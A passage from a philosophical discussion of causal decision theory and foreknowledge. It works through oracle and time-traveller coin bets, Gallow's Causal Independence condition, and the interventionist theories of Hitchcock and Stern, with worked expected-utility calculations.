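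It is debatable whether that quantity should be called chance. Price quotes Lewis's warning against using the name for anything except "something, knowledge of which could constrain rational credence". Centered chances pass this test only in an odd way. At worlds where you bet, the centered chance of heads is 1 or 0, so to learn it you would have to learn how the coin lands. If only Strong Centering applies, the centered chance is 50% at exactly the worlds where you decline, so learning that it was 50% would tell you that you were not going to bet. You could hardly use that information to decide whether to bet. You still need ordinary chances for the credences in the second step, and in the first step for worlds where you don't do the act.

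### A coin that only you can toss

Schwarz's *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals* (2008) describes a game for which the theories give different recommendations. A time traveller lets you toss a fair coin. You win $2 on heads and lose $1 on tails. He has already seen the day's results, and he tells you that all fair coins tossed today will land tails. Unlike the coin in the earlier bet, this one isn't tossed if you decline.

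With ordinary chances, Sobel's formula makes tossing worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50, which implies that you should play, even though you will lose a dollar. Lewis's formula, as Schwarz applies it, gives −$1, because you accept only one dependency hypothesis, that a toss would have an even chance of either result, and you are certain of tails given that you toss. It therefore implies that you should decline, whatever you expect to do. This assumes that V(AK) reflects the traveller's news. Gallow reads Lewis's formula as weighting outcomes by the chances themselves, which also makes tossing worth $0.50.

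Schwarz gets a less stable answer from the theories of Gibbard and Harper, Sobel and Joyce, because he applies them in a way that agrees with Strong Centering. If you are going to toss, the traveller's news is about your toss, and you will lose $1. If you are not, the news tells you nothing about how your coin would have landed, and tossing would have been an even gamble worth $0.50. With a credence of c that you will toss, the expected utility of tossing is

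c × (−$1) + (1 − c) × $0.50 = $0.50 − $1.50c

Tossing is better than declining if c is below ⅓ and worse if c is above ⅓. As Schwarz puts it, you should do whatever you think you won't do. (He writes that the value of tossing approaches −$2 as you become certain that you will toss, but this must be a slip, since you can lose only $1.) Neither choice satisfies William Harper's 1984 principle of ratifiability, which counts an option as irrational if, assuming you choose it, another has higher expected utility.

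Schwarz does not say which theory is right. He concludes that if you think you should clearly decline, counterfactuals are sometimes the wrong guide to your options, and you should prefer something like Lewis's theory. If you think that neither choice is rational, or that the answer depends on what you expect to do, the game is a counterexample to Lewis. The case for declining is strong, since anyone who tosses loses money and knows this in advance. But Lewis's formula gives that answer by treating tails as the result tossing would have, even at worlds where you never toss and where, on Schwarz's description, the coin could have landed either way.

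A reader of the post questioned that description. Counterfactuals depend on similarity to the actual world, so perhaps nobody can tell you about the actual world without also telling you about what would have happened. If you decline and every coin tossed today lands tails, the nearest world where your coin is tossed might be one where it lands tails too. But the other tosses don't influence yours, so it would be strange if they made it certain how your coin would have landed. Holding fixed the later events that your choice doesn't influence wouldn't help either, because if you decline, there is no toss of your coin to hold fixed.

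## Do centered chances give the right advice to someone who knows the future?

In Foreknown Loss, unlike in the time traveller's game, someone will toss the coin whatever you do. A bet on heads gains $100 if the coin lands heads and loses $50 if it lands tails. You know from the oracle that it will land tails, so you clearly shouldn't bet. Gallow accepts Strong Centering, as Rabinowicz did, but shows that the condition alone does not guarantee this advice.

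### Why Strong Centering isn't enough

Let b be your credence that you will bet. After the oracle's report, you consider only tails-worlds possible. At those where you bet, Strong Centering makes the utility of betting −$50. At those where you decline, Strong Centering doesn't apply. If the ordinary chances still hold there, the utility of betting remains $25. The expected utility of betting is therefore

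b × (−$50) + (1 − b) × $25 = $25 − $75b

Declining is worth $0, so betting is better if b is below ⅓ and worse if b is above ⅓. As in the time traveller's game, whichever choice you become sure of making looks like the wrong one.

Causal decision theory gives unstable advice of this kind in other cases too. In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper published in 1978, you must travel to Aleppo or Damascus. Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose, and his predictions are extremely reliable. If escaping him is worth 1 and meeting him is worth 0, the value of going to Aleppo equals your credence that you will go to Damascus, and the value of going to Damascus equals your credence that you will go to Aleppo. Gallow thinks it is a defect in a theory if an option stops being permissible as soon as you act on it. Still, he thinks these values correctly reflect what each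 journey would bring about. On the road to Aleppo, you should believe that Death is waiting there and that going to Damascus would save your life.

In the coin bet, by contrast, you still know after you decline that the coin will land tails, so you know that the bet would have lost. So $25 is the wrong value for what betting would have brought about.

### Morgenbesser's coin

The correction comes from an example that Michael Slote credited in 1978 to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. You refuse a bet on heads, someone tosses the coin, and it lands heads. "If you had taken the bet, you would have won" now seems certainly true. Yet when you refused, the chance of winning if you bet was only 50%. Strong Centering can't explain this, because you didn't take the bet. Gallow, like several other writers on counterfactuals, explains it by saying that when we suppose you had bet, we hold fixed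 whatever your betting would not have influenced, including both the coin's 50% chance of heads and the fact that it landed heads.

Gallow turns this into a condition on imaging functions called Causal Independence. Suppose that your choice has no causal influence on whether C is true. Then for every available act A:

W^A(C) = 1 if C is true at W, and 0 if C is false at W

In Foreknown Loss, your choice doesn't influence the toss, so at every tails-world the coin would still have landed tails if you had bet. The utility of betting is −$50 whether or not you actually bet there, and the expected utility is

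b × (−$50) + (1 − b) × (−$50) = −$50

Your expectations about your own choice no longer matter, and you should decline.

The condition takes the notion of causal influence for granted. That would be circular for someone who, like Lewis, wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, but a decision theorist can start from an agent's beliefs about what causes what. A similar condition is also supported by reasons unrelated to oracles. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment responds to examples by Arif Ahmed that seem to favour evidential decision theory by proposing that we judge an act by what happens at worlds where you perform it and every fact your decision doesn't affect is as it actually is.

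The abstract of *Letters from Long Ago* leaves open whether centered chances already satisfy Causal Independence, and the value of this bet depends on the answer. If the tails result counts even at worlds where you decline, betting could be worth −$50 on Rabinowicz's theory. If centered chances differ from ordinary ones only at worlds where the agent performs the act, betting is worth $25 − $75b on his theory.

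In a draft from March 2021, Gallow claimed that Lewis, Sobel and Rabinowicz had all understood the imaging function differently from him. He weakened this claim in the published paper, so Rabinowicz may have accepted the condition implicitly. Either way, Rabinowicz could add it without giving up Strong Centering. If you do A at W, W itself results, and W agrees with itself about everything your choice doesn't influence.

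### When the choice affects the coin

Causal Independence does not help when the foreknowledge concerns something the agent influences. In Gallow's case Choosing the Chances, you must flip either a black coin, which has a ⅔ chance of landing heads, or a white coin, which has a ⅔ chance of landing tails. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white coin, you neither win nor lose money. The oracle tells you that the coin you flip will land tails.

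With ordinary chances, flipping the black coin is worth ⅔ × $90 − ⅓ × $90 = $30 at every world, so you should flip it, although you know that you would lose $90. Strong Centering changes the figure to −$90 at worlds where you flip the black coin and it lands tails. At worlds where you flip the white coin, the figure is still $30, because there is no toss of the black coin to hold fixed. If b is now your credence that you will flip the black coin, the expected utility of flipping it is

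b × (−$90) + (1 − b) × $30 = $30 − $120b

Flipping the white coin is worth $0, so you should flip it if b is above ¼ and flip the black coin if b is below ¼. But whichever coin you settle on, the other looks better.

A natural objection is that you obviously shouldn't flip the black coin, since the coin will land tails whatever you do. Gallow answers that you don't know this. You know that the coin you flip will land tails, but you can influence whether it does, because you choose which coin to flip. He thinks the objection confuses having no control over what to believe about the toss with having no control over the toss.

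To correct for this, he imagines a better-informed observer watching a friend decide. If the friend flips the black coin, it lands tails and she loses $90, which she could have kept by flipping the white one. If she flips the white coin, then the oracle was talking about that coin, and the news is no evidence about how the black coin would have landed. She has turned down a bet with a ⅔ chance of winning, worth $30 on average. In both cases she has chosen the worse option, as the formula implies.

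The protest is still somewhat convincing. If the oracle is reliable, people who flip the black coin lose $90 and people who flip the white coin lose nothing, and they all know this in advance. A causal decision theorist can't treat that record as decisive, because people who take one box in Newcomb's problem also do better than people who take two. But the theory consistently favours taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, while it doesn't consistently favour either coin here.

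One could therefore accept Gallow's figures and add a further rule for choosing between the coins. The rule could, for example, compare how far each choice falls short of its alternative. Someone who flips the black coin is $90 worse off than she would have been, while someone who flips the white coin has given up $30 on average, so the rule would favour the white coin. Gallow defends only the utilities, not the unstable advice, and has explored revisions of causal decision theory that would remove the instability.

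The pauper's decision about armour is unstable in the opposite way. Let b be his credence that he will buy it, and suppose he is certain that he will survive. At worlds where he buys armour, Strong Centering makes buying worth 10, while going without has its ordinary value of 2. At worlds where he goes without, Strong Centering makes going without worth 11, while buying has its ordinary value of 9. The expected utilities are:

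Buying: 10b + 9(1 − b) = 9 + b

Going without: 2b + 11(1 − b) = 11 − 9b

These are equal when b is ⅕. Above that he should buy the armour, and below it he should save his money, so the theory endorses whichever choice he is fairly confident of making. Gallow defends these figures too. If the pauper goes without armour and survives, buying it would have cost him his savings and exposed him to a 10% risk of death. If he buys it and survives, it very probably saved his life.

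Adam Bales argued in 2016 that causal decision theorists can get either definite answer by choosing a suitable imaging function. Gallow replies that the functions Bales used violate either Causal Independence or Strong Centering, so they give bad advice about one of the coins.

### Supposing the act before using the evidence

Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) presents a theory that firmly rejects the black coin. Hitchcock builds on a 1994 proposal by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, who represented decisions with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, they suppose that an *intervention* from outside the system makes the agent perform it. The intervention removes the influence of the act's usual causes but leaves the act's effects in place.

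Gallow restates Hitchcock's theory in terms of imaging, which shows that it differs from Sobel's formula in the order of two steps. Let P₀ be the agent's credences before any evidence and E her total evidence. In Sobel's formula, she first conditions P₀ on E and then images the result on the act. Hitchcock has her image P₀ on the act first and then condition on E:

H(A) = Σ_W P₀^A(W | E) · V(W)

The order makes no difference unless E includes evidence about something that the act influences. Applied to the coins and the armour, Hitchcock's formula gives:

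| Act | After supposing the act | After adding the oracle's report | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the fair coin | heads ½, tails ½ | tails 1 | −$50 |
| Flip the black coin | heads ⅔, tails ⅓ | tails 1 | −$90 |
| Buy armour | survive 0.9, die 0.1 | survive 1 | 10 |
| Go without armour | survive 0.1, die 0.9 | survive 1 | 11 |

Declining the bet and flipping the white coin are each worth $0, so you should do both, and the pauper should save his money. This advice doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do, because the first step supposes that she performs the act.

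Gallow objects that the same procedure can recommend acts that achieve nothing. In a case he learned from John Roberts, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You can put a decorative sticker on either gift, but this doesn't affect who gets which. The oracle tells you that the gift you put the sticker on contains the toy.

Say you originally thought that each gift was equally likely to contain the toy, and that getting the toy is worth 1 to you and getting coal is worth 0. If you suppose that you put the sticker on your own gift and then add the oracle's report, you are certain to have the toy. If you suppose that you put it on your sister's gift and then add the report, you are certain to have the coal. Hitchcock's values for the two acts are therefore 1 and 0, and by those values you should put the sticker on your own gift.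 But Santa has already packed the gifts, so according to causal decision theory both acts are worth the same, namely your credence that he gave you the toy.

Gallow illustrates the mistake by imagining that your sister must decide and that you can see inside the gifts. If she values the toy at $100, she would pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. You can see that she would be wasting her money, whichever gift has the toy. Roberts concluded instead that placing the sticker causes Santa to have given you the toy. Someone who accepts that kind of backward causation, as Price does, won't be persuaded by the objection. But a theory that favours the sticker doesn't evaluate acts only by what they cause in the ordinary sense, even if it gives appealing advice about the black coin.

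### Treating the future as settled

Reuben Stern found a similar fault in Hitchcock's theory and proposed a correction. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* (2021) includes an example by Nevin Climenhaga in which a burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random and break down the door if he needs to. Your crystal ball shows that your door will be down tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, which would hurt a little but wouldn't affect which house he picks.

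Suppose the pain is equivalent to losing $10 and a burglary would cost you $10,000. On Hitchcock's method, if you kick the door, your kick accounts for the damage and the probability of a burglary is still 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is $10 + $10 = $20. If you don't kick it, a burglar is almost certainly responsible, and the expected loss is close to $10,000. On this method, you should therefore kick down your own door, although this does nothing to keep the burglar away. The problem comes from conditioning on a common effect. The kick and the burglary are independent, but once you know that the door is down, either explanation makes the other less likely.

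Stern's solution is to treat the foreknown fact as the result of an intervention too. Let F be the foreknowledge, and let P₁ be the agent's credences given only her ordinary evidence. The agent then images P₁ on the act and F together:

S(A) = Σ_W P₁^(A and F)(W) · V(W)

The door is now down for reasons unconnected with you or the burglar. The probability of a burglary is 1 in 1,000 whatever you do, so kicking costs $20 and refraining costs $10. The values of the two coin bets are still −$50 and −$90, because the procedure holds tails fixed in each. Stern justifies the procedure by arguing that a deliberating agent must treat her choice as irrelevant to anything she already has evidence about. He finds a precedent in the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that our present choices are, for us, irrelevant to past events.

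However, this procedure can also discard useful evidence. Suppose your third option is to pay $50 to move all your belongings to a friend's house. On Stern's method, the expected loss from staying put is only $10, so moving them isn't worth $50. Yet unless you are going to kick the door down yourself, the crystal ball has given you excellent reason to expect a burglar. Stern acknowledges in a note that treating foreknowledge as an intervention can break its connection with background facts that affect what an act is likely to cause, and he leaves this general problem for later work.

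Gallow objects that agents shouldn't always hold their foreknowledge fixed. Stern imagines an oracle telling you that your lungs will blacken. Smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, so Stern concludes that you may as well enjoy smoking. Gallow adds the assumption that you are confident only smoking blackens lungs. If you smoke and die of cancer, your choice killed you, even though the oracle foretold the blackening. If you find yourself deciding not to smoke, you gain evidence that the oracle was wrong or that you misremembered what she said. Gallow compares this to knowing that you will miss a meeting because you are going to stay in bed. That knowledge doesn't excuse staying in bed, because you would lose it if you got up.

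A choice between $1 and $100 makes the difficulty clearer. The oracle tells you that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. On Stern's method, you hold this fixed while supposing that you take the $1, so you still end up $100 richer. Taking $1 is then as good as taking $100, so you may do either. If the oracle instead tells you that you will take the $100, it is unclear how to evaluate taking the $1, because you would have to suppose both that you take only the $1 and that you take only the $100.

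Stern's *The Chances of Choices* (2024) replies that the method was meant only for agents who can treat their foreknowledge as true for reasons independent of their choice, and that Gallow misapplies it to agents who can't. On Stern's view, if an agent is certain that her foreknowledge is true because of the choice she is making, then she has no genuine choice, the standards of practical rationality don't apply, and it doesn't matter what she does.

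Stern supports this with a principle called Chance Indifference, under which a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. Chances in his account are relative to the agent's evidence, so a report about an effect of her choice can make them unequal. Suppose the pauper has a 50% chance of buying armour before he hears that he will survive. Given the news, the chance that he buys it is (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%, so his choice is no longer genuine. The same calculation for the black coin lowers the chance of flipping it from 50% to 33%.

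This reply avoids giving bad advice by giving no advice, but a person who has heard that she will be $100 richer can still take either sum, and it is hard to believe that nothing counts in favour of the larger one. The reply also casts doubt on Stern's earlier advice about the black coin, because an agent who is sure that the result comes from the coin she chooses to flip would apparently have no genuine choice either. Stern allows that Chance Indifference may be naive and probably false. If so, he thinks its failure could be the start of a new argument against causal decision theory.
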